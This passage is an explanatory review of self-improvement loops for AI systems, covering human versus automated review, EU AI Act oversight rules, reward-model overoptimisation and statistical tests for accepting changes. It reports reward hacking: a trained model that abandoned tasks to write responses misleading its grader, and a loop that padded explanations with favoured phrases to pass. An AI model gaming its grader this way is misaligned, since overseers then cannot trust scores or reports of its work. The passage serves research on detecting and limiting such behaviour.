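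*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) goes further and argues against compulsory human review for most software changes. It argues that when an agent's code looks right and passes its tests, scrutinizing it takes so much effort that reviewers just approve it, so the review delays the change and only makes it appear safer. Monperrus would have other agents review routine changes and keep people for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. This is a position paper with no new experiment, and its proposal relies partly on agreement among several agents, whose mistakes may overlap, as Li and Hai found.

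The best recent figures on AI reviewers partly support both final approval by people and final approval by models. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source software that had each introduced a bug people later confirmed. The best review agent named the bug among its top five comments for 71.9% of the changes, up from 47.7% for the best agent five months earlier.

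Human reviewers had caught some of these bugs before the change went in and missed the rest. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs they had caught and 64.2% of the bugs people found only later. The human reviewers or the agent working alone would therefore have let through many bugs that the other could catch. The benchmark includes only bugs that people eventually found, and these figures do not count false alarms.

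The agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on two private codebases. They also struggled with large, mixed changes and with bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project. Yang and colleagues recommend matching the amount of human and automated review to the complexity of the change.

### Choosing what people review

A team that can't read every change can read a random sample, which works well for measuring how often the loop goes wrong. Suppose the loop accepts 60 changes a day, and reviewers read a tenth of them and recognise half the bad ones they read. Over 20 working days they read 120 changes. If 30% of accepted changes are bad, they will find about 18, which is more than enough to show that the loop needs fixing.

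Having people review only a random sample of changes is poor protection against rare disasters. If one change in 1,000 is catastrophic, a team that reviews 60 changes a month has about a 6% chance of finding a catastrophic one that month. By the time the team finds one, it may already be live. The sample should also include changes that the grader rejected, so that the team can estimate how many good changes the grader blocks.

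The alternative is to sort changes by risk and send only the serious ones to a person. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes a system at Salesforce, a business software company, that works this way. Contributors use an AI generator to write reusable skills for agents. An improvement loop collects the comments that human reviewers keep making on those skills and edits the generator's instructions to prevent the same faults. Each cycle is limited to five improvements and 100 changed lines, and a person reviews the result. Elsewhere in the same codebase, changes to test datasets, add-on skills and bot settings can be merged without human review once they pass automated tests and a bot's review and any comments are resolved.

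Classifying test datasets as low risk is questionable because a faulty test can affect every later decision that relies on it, whereas a faulty skill mainly affects the agents that use it. A change's risk class should depend on what the change can influence and how easily someone can undo it, which may have little to do with its length. Who assigns the class also matters, because if the grader decides which changes a person sees, its worst mistakes can go unseen even if it never formally approves anything.

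Sechdeva hopes eventually to make the human reviewer optional even for the core skills. But the loop learns from reviewers' comments, and Sechdeva acknowledges that it learns nothing from a team that approves everything without comment. Removing the reviewers would therefore remove the loop's source of information about changing standards. When the rules for the skills' header fields changed after the sixth cycle, the loop detected that its instructions were outdated through comments on five proposed skills.

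People can also review the rules and leave individual changes to software. They approve the rubric, the test cases, the limits on each edit and the acceptance rule, and the loop runs within them. Aghion and Tirole's model allows for this, since a principal can delegate the right to make some decisions and keep the rest. The amount people have to read no longer grows with the number of changes, and they spend their time on the goal, where their judgement is most valuable.

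Some of Anthropic's figures suggest that people take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to run a command. However, users may disagree with plans more often, and the figures do not show whether the rejections were right. The greater weakness of reviewing rules is that a rule can look sensible until someone sees which changes it accepts. The shop's manager might well have approved a test that rewards correct refunds, and noticed the problem only after reading the rewritten instructions. A team that reviews rules therefore still needs to read some of the changes those rules accept, and needs a procedure for altering the rules and the grader.

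### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, once the Act's duties for those systems apply. These systems include AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, and many systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with oversight measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

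The article requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A person who only clicks "approve" would have formal authority but might not provide the effective oversight that the article requires.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every change in an improvement loop. It applies only to high-risk systems, a category that would normally include a tool that ranks job applicants but not an ordinary AI shop assistant. The provider of the ranking tool could not satisfy the article just by having someone approve each new version, because people would also need to be able to override the tool's judgements about applicants. The article comes closest to requiring approval of individual decisions for systems that identify people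 remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

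## Does optimisation find the grader's mistakes?

How far a loop needs human approval, or checks that the grader cannot override, depends partly on what happens to a grader's mistakes once the loop selects by its scores. Suppose a grader gives full marks to any answer with a certain flaw, and one draft in 1,000 has that flaw. In a single evaluation the mistake hardly matters, because it affects one grade in 1,000. But a loop that writes n drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one will probably keep a flawed draft if there is one among them, and the chance of that is

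1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is 1% for ten drafts, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. The grader's error rate on ordinary drafts is the same in all three cases.

### The 2022 over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes as a loop pushes a score higher. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and measured the result with the large one.

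They tracked d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. When the loop keeps the best of n drafts, the large model's score follows

R = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how much optimisation improves real quality at first, and β how quickly that return falls. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For the best of n drafts, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n, so if quality peaked at 25 drafts, it would be back where it started at about 23,000. Beyond that, the top-scoring draft would be worse on average than one chosen at random. The researchers fitted the first formula to data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

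Random noise in the grader cannot explain the decline. If a score is true quality X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, both with an average of zero, a draft that scores x has an expected quality of

x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If draft quality and the grader's error have equal variances, then on average half of a high score's excess above the mean is error, but higher-scoring drafts are still better on average. Quality falls only if the grader's errors are worse on the unusual outputs that optimisation produces.

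Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed more improvement before the decline. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also estimated, but did not test, the benefit of retraining the grader at k equal stages. Under their assumptions, this adds βd log k to the final quality, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount.

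*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the grader.

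The 2022 experiments did not measure any difference between the large reward model's judgements and those of real people. They also used models of the GPT-3 generation. The researchers thought these models were too weak to manipulate a grader, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

### Training against rubrics

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested whether a rubric's explicit criteria are harder to exploit than a single learned score. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with gpt-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, gpt-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the trained model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while gpt-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Greater strictness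 alone could explain why Sonnet's marks were lower, but not why they fell while gpt-4o-mini's rose.

Yang, Guo and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion earned a reward every time. On the science questions, the stronger model's average score late in training was 57.4% with half the criteria left out, compared with 50.4% when none were. Even with half left out, the score fell 16 points from its peak.

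*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the grader's errors more directly. At each checkpoint, the researchers listed the criteria that the grader newly counted as met, then calculated what share of these, weighted by importance, a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
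|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, gpt-4o-mini wrongly credited criteria two to four times as often as gpt-oss-120b. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b, so the earlier test understated the difference. The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, claims that the answer never stated, and related ideas in place of the required one.

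The model trained under the stronger grader also scored higher on HealthBench. It had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended, while the model trained under gpt-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. This is good evidence that a better grader can delay or prevent the decline over a run of that length, although the experiment included only one model per condition.

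A better grader did not make up for what the rubric left out. When comparing medical answers using the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120b as grader to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, but it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, so a model could raise its score by adding material even when some of it was wrong.

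Results for gpt-oss-120b also vary between experiments. It produced the worst model on the 1,000-prompt sample in the comparison of five graders by Liu, Harrington and colleagues. There it gave one mark for the whole rubric, whereas in the panel study it judged each criterion separately. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a grader's resistance may depend on how it gives marks as well as on which model it uses.

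### Graders that reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, which usually makes it a more accurate grader. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these steps also make the grader harder to exploit. Following the 2022 design, they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores of a reference model, gpt-oss-120b, then used the Qwen3 models as graders to train other language models.

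| Grader used in training | Agreement with the reference (100 is perfect) | Reference's score for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Poor by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, but not taught the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Poor by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, taught the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | High at the end |
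| 8B, reasoning, taught the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | High at the end |

A grader's agreement with the reference on ordinary responses did not predict the outcome. The third and fourth graders agreed with the reference almost equally often, but the reference scored the resulting models very differently. Among graders without reasoning, larger ones gave higher peaks and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Nor did a penalty for moving away from the original model.

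The last two rows look less like a success for reasoning graders once you read the responses. One of the high-scoring models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing the tasks and instead wrote responses that misled the reference grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, and rewriting the reference grader's instructions several times did not stop it. The same model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. That put it ahead of several much more capable models, although models trained from two other starting points did not do as well on the benchmark.

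This is the kind of manipulation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected from more capable models. It also limits what anyone can conclude from a stronger grader's scores. If the stronger grader's score falls while the training grader's rises, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the system may have improved, or it may have found a weakness both graders share.

### Which mistakes training reaches first

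Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, avoided this uncertainty by using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small model on a grader's verdicts alone, while a separate program checked the answers without affecting the reward. They studied 14 kinds of empty or formulaic response that some graders wrongly accept. If the model writes N responses per training step, produces one of these kinds with probability p, and the grader accepts it with probability f, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step is

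N · p · f.

Lyu and colleagues call this exposure. With N at 256, as in their runs, a flaw that appears in 2% of responses and gets past the grader 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A flaw that appears in 0.1% of responses and gets past the grader 90% of the time has an exposure of only 0.23, even though an audit of the grader alone would rank it as more serious.

In 12 of the 36 main runs, training exploited a flaw in the grader. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the grader accepted most often in only six. Training exploited flaws only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted response is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so has a larger effect on the model. VeriGate gives the grader the most control on prompts of this kind.

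More accurate graders were not always harder to exploit. One that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, was exploited in one of three. But xVerify, a small model made for checking answers, accepted almost none of the formulaic responses and was not exploited in any run. A grader can therefore withstand this much optimisation pressure, at least when it compares an answer with a known one.

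These experiments also count against the idea that optimisation will find any mistake a grader makes. The flaws appeared in only 19 of about 175,000 natural responses from the model, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them through extra training. When they planted none, no run showed exploitation within 300 steps. A longer run could turn out differently, since the misleading strategy that Liu, Yu and colleagues found emerged only after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants known biases in the grader.

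Fixed rules have the same weakness. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One rule scored only the form of the response and favoured refusal. A stronger model judged that 42.6% of responses from a 2-billion-parameter model trained with this rule exploited it, compared with 18.3% from a 32-billion-parameter model. More than half of even the larger model's responses were worse than before this training.

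Matching keywords against a reference answer helped at every model size. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence then raised the smaller model's exploitation rate from 25.5% to 27.7%. On a separate set of questions about charts, using a model to check the evidence reduced exploitation. The tasks differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but replacing a grader with a crude rule can evidently increase exploitation.

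### Wahi's field cases

Wahi's cases come from loops that edit instructions, so they resemble the nightly loop more closely than training experiments do. Wahi says there are eleven failures but labels twelve, which are arranged here by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Would they also mislead an exact scorer? |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's judgement | Overrating tidy but dangerous code; ranking a trivial fault above a serious one; rejecting a sound explanation for its wording; choosing a score before giving reasons; rewarding stock phrases | No |
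| Scoring software | Giving a default rating to unreadable output; crashing on a valid answer in a new format; failing correct quotations that were too short | Yes |
| Labels | Reversed labels; a case with an absurd expected answer | Yes |
| Test conditions | Access to the expected answers; tuning on too few cases | Yes |

Seven of the twelve failures do not depend on a model's judgement. For example, an agent with access to the expected answers would defeat an exact test just as easily. These seven are good evidence of the need for careful engineering but weak evidence for limiting model-based graders in particular. The counts also do not show how common each cause is, because Wahi recorded failures as they turned up rather than searching systematically.

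The clearest example of a fault outside the grader comes from Wahi, who was tuning a grader of code quality. The loop kept whichever instructions brought the grader's ratings closest to the reference ratings. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned text that the software could not read, so it silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop accepted the edit.

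For example, if the reference ratings are 2, 3 and 4, a generous grader that gives 4, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1.33. A grader that gives 3 every time has an average error of only 0.67, although its scores don't distinguish better code from worse. The edit was accepted on the basis of fixed arithmetic, without any model judging it. A deterministic check that rejected unreadable output could have prevented the mistake.

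The deleted rules had a similar cause. Software that converted reviewers' comments into labels looked for a particular piece of text and marked a clause as compliant when that text was missing. The agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked required tax clauses, but this counted as a mistake under the label. The loop then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Any scorer that used the label as the correct answer would have favoured the same edit.

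In the case of the stock phrases, the loop did exploit the grader's judgement. The grader compared the agent's explanations with a reviewer's and favoured certain terms. The proposer instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a set passage full of those terms, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi reports no change in how precisely the agent identified defects.

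The size of the jump is uncertain. Wahi's compliance suites, which score explanations in this way, have at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, while 80.0% must be out of 5, 10 or 15. Unless the figures are averages, they cover different numbers of cases. Still, Wahi's loops ran for about five rounds at a time, which shows that a loop does not need thousands of drafts to find a grader's weakness. A language-model proposer can probably work out what a grader rewards from a few verdicts, so the number of drafts may understate the optimisation pressure on the grader.

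Wahi describes other failures of judgement that a loop could exploit, but for most of them does not report that a loop did. In one, a grader gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, though it would run out of memory under sustained load, and a human expert gave it 1. In another, the grader praised the defensive error handling of code that discarded every error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that Wahi's cases are concrete observations of failure but not a controlled comparison.

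### Can better instructions fix a grader?

Wahi argues that rewriting a grader's rubric does little good, based on six rounds of changes to the instructions of the code-quality grader.

| Round | Change to the instructions | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
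| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for leaks in interface code | 23 of 54 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 of 54 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly seems to help, but the evidence is thin. The final grader matched three more repositories than the original and five more than the version before it. Even if those five were the only verdicts to change, chance would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16. The fall in average error is somewhat better evidence because it also reflects ratings that moved closer without matching exactly.

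The labels are also in doubt, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories and a model tuned to their ratings labelled the other 39. Wahi also reports that the grader, using the final instructions, agreed with people on 12 of the 15 repositories in a tuning set (80%). If those are the 15 that the engineers rated, the grader matched only 16 of the 39 model-made labels (41%). Wahi attributes the difference to tuning on too few cases. Errors in the model's labels could also contribute, in which case the score on all 54 repositories would understate the grader's agreement with people.

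The experiment also does not fully separate instructions from what Wahi calls structural constraints, because the required order of the answer is itself part of the instructions. A fairer conclusion is that four particular changes to one rubric did not help one grader. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* likewise warns against concluding that rubric changes are generally ineffective.

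Other work shows that rubrics and reasoning can help graders. When Liu, Yu and colleagues gave an untrained 14-billion-parameter grader rubrics written by the reference model for each task, its agreement with that model rose from 41.7 to 60.9. Training raised agreement to 87.8, and rubrics then added only about two points. In a separate test, where graders picked the better of two responses, reasoning raised an untrained model's accuracy from 79.8% to 85.0% and a trained model's from 90.0% to 94.8%. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) leaves the grader unchanged and derives its rubric from known task outcomes, which reduces how often the grader passes failed work.

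Wahi is therefore probably wrong if the claim is that instructions cannot make a grader more accurate. But the evidence supports Wahi on the claim that matters more for authority, that a more accurate grader may still fail under optimisation. The 14-billion-parameter grader with both training and rubrics agreed with the reference more often than any other grader in the experiment, and the model trained on its scores still turned out badly.

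### Measuring errors on optimised outputs

A designer needs to know how often the grader is wrong about the outputs that a loop has selected, and how that error rate changes as the loop continues. Neither agreement on ordinary outputs nor examples of exploited graders provide this information.

To measure it, researchers could save the outputs that a grader approves after different amounts of optimisation, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds. People who do not know which round an output came from would then judge it, or an exact test would where one exists. The error rate after k rounds is

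e(k) = wrongly approved outputs after k rounds / all outputs approved after k rounds.

Running the same loop with a weaker and a stronger grader would show whether a better grader lowers the whole curve, flattens it, or only delays its rise. The comparison should also include a judgement of quality made without the rubric, since a grader can apply an incomplete rubric correctly and still approve worse work.

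Existing studies each cover part of this test. The panel study tracked wrongly given credit throughout training, but it relied on other models to identify the errors. Those models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but only on ordinary responses. Lyu and colleagues had an exact reference, but they planted the flaws themselves and used a task that can be graded without judgement. Wahi studied the right kind of loop but did not measure the grader's errors in each round.

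The panel study also offers a cheaper warning sign for loops that train a model's weights. The researchers let the trained model see the rubric, sampled its answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same point as the panel's score, within 100 training steps. When the weaker grader was used for training, its score gave no warning. A designer can use the likelihood to decide when to stop, but not to judge whether the last accepted change was good.

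If e(k) stayed low and flat for a particular grader and kind of work, a designer could reasonably let that grader decide for as many rounds as the test covered. If e(k) rose, the curve would show how many rounds the loop could run before it needed a new grader or an outside check. The result would apply only to similar proposers, because a more capable one might need only ten rounds to find mistakes that took an earlier one a thousand.

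## How much evidence should a change need?

A loop can accept bad changes without exploiting any weakness in its scorer, because scores on a small test set vary by chance. Suppose a rewrite of the shop assistant's instructions makes the assistant no better or worse overall, but changes the result on eight of 40 test cases. Each of the eight is as likely to be a new pass as a new failure, so there is a 36% chance that the new passes outnumber the new failures. If a loop tests 20 such rewrites, each on new cases, and keeps every one that raises the score, it will accept about seven of them.

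Most loops save money by reusing the same cases in every round. A new version replaces the current one only if it scores higher on those cases, so if the system always answers a case the same way, its recorded score can never fall. The score climbs whether or not the system is improving. *Scale and Selection* (2026) applied this rule to robot agents for 30 rounds. With 10 reused cases, success on those cases rose from 30% to 70%, but success on separate tasks rose only from 51% to 54%. With 100 reused cases, success on those cases rose less, from 41% to 60%, but success on the separate tasks reached 67%.

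### The winner's curse

A loop that picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one with a large positive measurement error, even if the errors average zero over all candidates. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of e, the best score will on average be κe too high. The multiplier κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If the candidates' true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of s, the winner leads the average candidate by

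κ√(s² + e²),

and, as with a noisy grader's scores, only a share of that lead is real, here s²/(s² + e²). With four candidates, s = 6 points and e = 8 points, the winner appears 10.3 points better than average, but only 3.7 of those points are real.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this model on loops in which language models rewrite their own instructions. With 16 test cases, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the task and model. After the first round, most rewrites also made the system worse, which adds to the problem because a harmful change needs a large lucky error to be accepted. If a change lowers true performance by 8 points and the error has a standard deviation of 8 points, the loop will accept the change 16% of the time, and when accepted it will appear to gain about 4 points on average.

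More cases reduce the error, but slowly. If two versions get different results on a share q of cases and the true gain is Δ, the measured gain over n new cases has a standard deviation of

√((q − Δ²) / n).

When two versions differ on about 15% of cases, the standard error of the difference in their scores is roughly 10 percentage points with 16 cases and 2.4 points with 256. A test that accepts a useless change 5% of the time and detects a real gain 80% of the time needs about 90 cases for a gain of 10 points, 370 for 5 points and 1,500 for 2.5 points.

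Very small tests can let through serious faults. In *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026), a loop accepted four of nine edits that broke a tool file when it judged each edit on three games. It accepted edits that left the file intact at about the same rate. When it judged each edit on ten games, it accepted none of the 12 that broke the file. The samples were small, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

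### How PACE tests a change

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, replaces the greedy gate with a betting game. The test starts with a stake of 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same case.
2. If both pass or both fail, the test discards the case as a tie.
3. If only the candidate passes, the stake is multiplied by 1.5. If only the incumbent passes, it is multiplied by 0.5.
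4. If the stake reaches 20, the loop accepts the candidate. If the cases run out first, the loop rejects it.

When the candidate is no better, a win is at most as likely as a loss, so the stake does not grow on average (half of 1.5 plus half of 0.5 is 1). Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a stake ever reaches 20 to one in 20, which is the test's 5% error level. The limit holds no matter when the test stops, so the loop can save money by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

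Eight straight wins are enough, because they raise the stake to 25.6. After an early loss, nine wins raise it only to 19.2, so the candidate needs a tenth, which brings it to 28.8. Each further loss takes about 1.7 extra wins to offset.

The size of the bet also determines which improvements the test can find. The stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the cases on which the two versions differ. A candidate that wins 60% of them is better than the incumbent, but PACE will miss it about half the time, no matter how many cases are available. A smaller bet would detect small gains more reliably but would take longer to confirm large ones.

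ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, mainly with school mathematics problems. In each round, the proposer suggested one edit to the instructions, and the loop decided whether to keep it based on 40 reused cases. A separate set of 120 cases measured the edit's real effect. In some runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove for a large gain. In others, no large gain was available and the model's answers varied randomly.

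| Runs | Greedy: accepted per run (share false) | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: accepted per run (share false) | PACE: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain, 1.5B model | 3.4 (42%) | +57 points | 1.0 (0%) | +57 points |
| Planted gain, 3B model | 3.0 (30%) | +54 points | 1.0 (0%) | +74 points |
| No large gain, 0.5B model | 20.7 (82%) | −5 points | 0.3 (33%) | 0 |
| No large gain, 1.5B model | 15.3 (72%) | −3 points | 0.3 (33%) | −1 point |
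| No large gain, 3B model | 13.3 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in the number of accepted changes is convincing. PACE's error rates are much less certain, since each 0% comes from five accepted changes and each 33% apparently from a single one. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases did about as well as PACE, so most of the benefit comes from demanding real evidence, not from its betting method. Early stopping let PACE use about 18% fewer cases than the greedy gate in the runs with a planted gain. When the planted gain was only about 18 points, PACE achieved 14 points and the greedy gate 18, though 17% of the changes the greedy gate accepted were harmful.

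PACE's guarantee covers each candidate rather than a whole run, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could make up to five false commits on average. The guarantee also assumes that earlier results on the same cases did not shape the candidate, which is rarely true when a loop reuses its test set. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and relies on the experiments to show that the test still works.

### The cost of a guarantee for the whole run

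Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, extend the guarantee to a whole run by dividing the permitted error among the tests. With a total of 5%, test number k can have an error level of

0.05 / (k(k + 1)),

which is 2.5% for the first test and about 0.045% for the tenth. However many tests follow, these levels never add up to more than 5%. With PACE's bets, the tenth candidate would need a stake of 2,200, or 19 straight wins instead of eight.

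Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a loop tuned a numerical method. When the loop accepted changes after a quick screening, 76.5% of runs included a false commit. With the divided error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the loop needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing each change at the 5% level did equally well with fewer comparisons. In other simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a false commit from 3–4% to 0.2% or less, but it also blocked more real improvements, and the systems ended up worse. Almost all the false commits it prevented were of changes that had no effect. A guarantee for the whole run therefore makes sense mainly when a single bad change could do serious damage.

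This guarantee also needs valid new evidence for every test. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which builds on the method, leaves open whether its protection still holds when the proposer adapts to the test.

The evidence needed can also increase as the system improves. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, require the gain on tasks the system was failing to exceed the largest loss the change could cause elsewhere. Suppose a system fails 20% of its tasks, and a change may alter its results on the rest by up to 5 points on average. The possible loss is 4 points overall, so the change must improve results on the failed tasks by more than 20 points. If the system fails only 5% of its tasks, the required improvement is more than 95 points. Measuring the losses a change actually causes, as Cai and colleagues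 also propose, loosens the requirement.

### Hu and Tang's test of whole runs

Hu and Tang pre-registered their hypotheses and design, writing them down before the main experiment began. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the first run began, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete. Each run had 20 rounds, and in each round a proposer suggested four rewrites of a Qwen2.5 model's instructions. The loop chose among them using 16, 64 or 256 reused test cases, and Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 held-out cases. The proposer learned from failures in a separate pool, so the number of test cases affected only the loop's decisions. They ran each main configuration eight times.

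The table gives results for the greedy gate. The overstatement is the loop's final score minus its accuracy on the held-out cases.

| Task and model | Real gain, 16 cases | Overstatement, 16 cases | Real gain, 256 cases | Overstatement, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type, 1.5B | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| Sorting questions by type, 7B | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| Sorting bank customers' messages, 1.5B | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
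| School mathematics, 1.5B | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test cases and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger test set led to greater real gains in sorting questions, but not clearly in the other two tasks.

Hu and Tang also compared the greedy gate with three stricter rules: a paired test at the 5% level, a threshold set from pilot runs, and a split rule that chose a rewrite on half the cases and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. None reliably improved the final result. With 16 cases, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below the greedy gate on average, and the split rule ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the pilot-based rule ran from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better, so any average benefit is probably small. On sorting questions,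 the 5% test ended 7.4 points below the greedy gate with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one.

A strict rule can lose this much because the early rewrites of a one-sentence instruction often bring large gains. With 16 cases, the 5% test accepted only three changes across all 16 question-sorting runs. The greedy gate may also become stricter by itself when it reuses cases, because an incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score and later candidates have to beat it. Hu and Tang found signs of this effect, which they call lock-in, but did not isolate its cause. When they replayed single decisions on new cases, where lock-in cannot occur, the pilot-based rule did beat the greedy gate.

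### Why the two papers reached different results

PACE reported that the greedy gate can make a system worse when no real improvement is available. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in three early runs on bank messages with 16 cases, where accuracy fell by 5.4 points on average. In the eight pre-registered runs it fell by only 0.6 points, and four of the eight lost accuracy. Five of the 12 changes the greedy gate accepted in those runs were harmful, but they did not add up to a clear decline.

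Hu and Tang did not include PACE among the rules in their pre-registered runs, so this is not a failed replication of PACE as a whole. They used the published test only when replaying single decisions, and a variant of it in some early runs. The loops also differed. PACE tests one edit at a time, while Hu and Tang's rules choose the best of four, which makes a lucky pick more likely. Hu and Tang's loops started from a basic instruction that was often easy to improve, while ZayxShawn either planted one large gain or left almost nothing to find.

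How an experiment handles randomness may matter most. In ZayxShawn's runs without a planted gain, the model's answers varied between attempts, so an incumbent with a lucky score could score lower the next time and lose to a useless edit. Hu and Tang stored one result for each instruction and case, so the incumbent kept its lucky score. This could explain why the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run in ZayxShawn's paper but fewer than two per run on bank messages in Hu and Tang's, though neither paper tested this explanation.

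A designer can reasonably use a strict test when good changes are rare and scores vary from run to run, and a looser one when early changes are likely to help. The designer should not treat the score used for selection as a measure of progress in either case. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the score of the version that happened to win from the performance the whole search procedure would deliver on new cases.

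The overstatement also affects newer models and established tools. Hu and Tang gave Qwen3.5-4B a competent starting instruction and 16 test cases. Over the first four runs on each of two sorting tasks, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, while real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0 points. For GEPA, a tool that rewrites instructions, the reported gain on sorting questions was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. But giving GEPA more test cases did not increase its real gains. The budget was fixed, so a small test set let it try about ten times as many versions, which may have made up for the poorer decisions.

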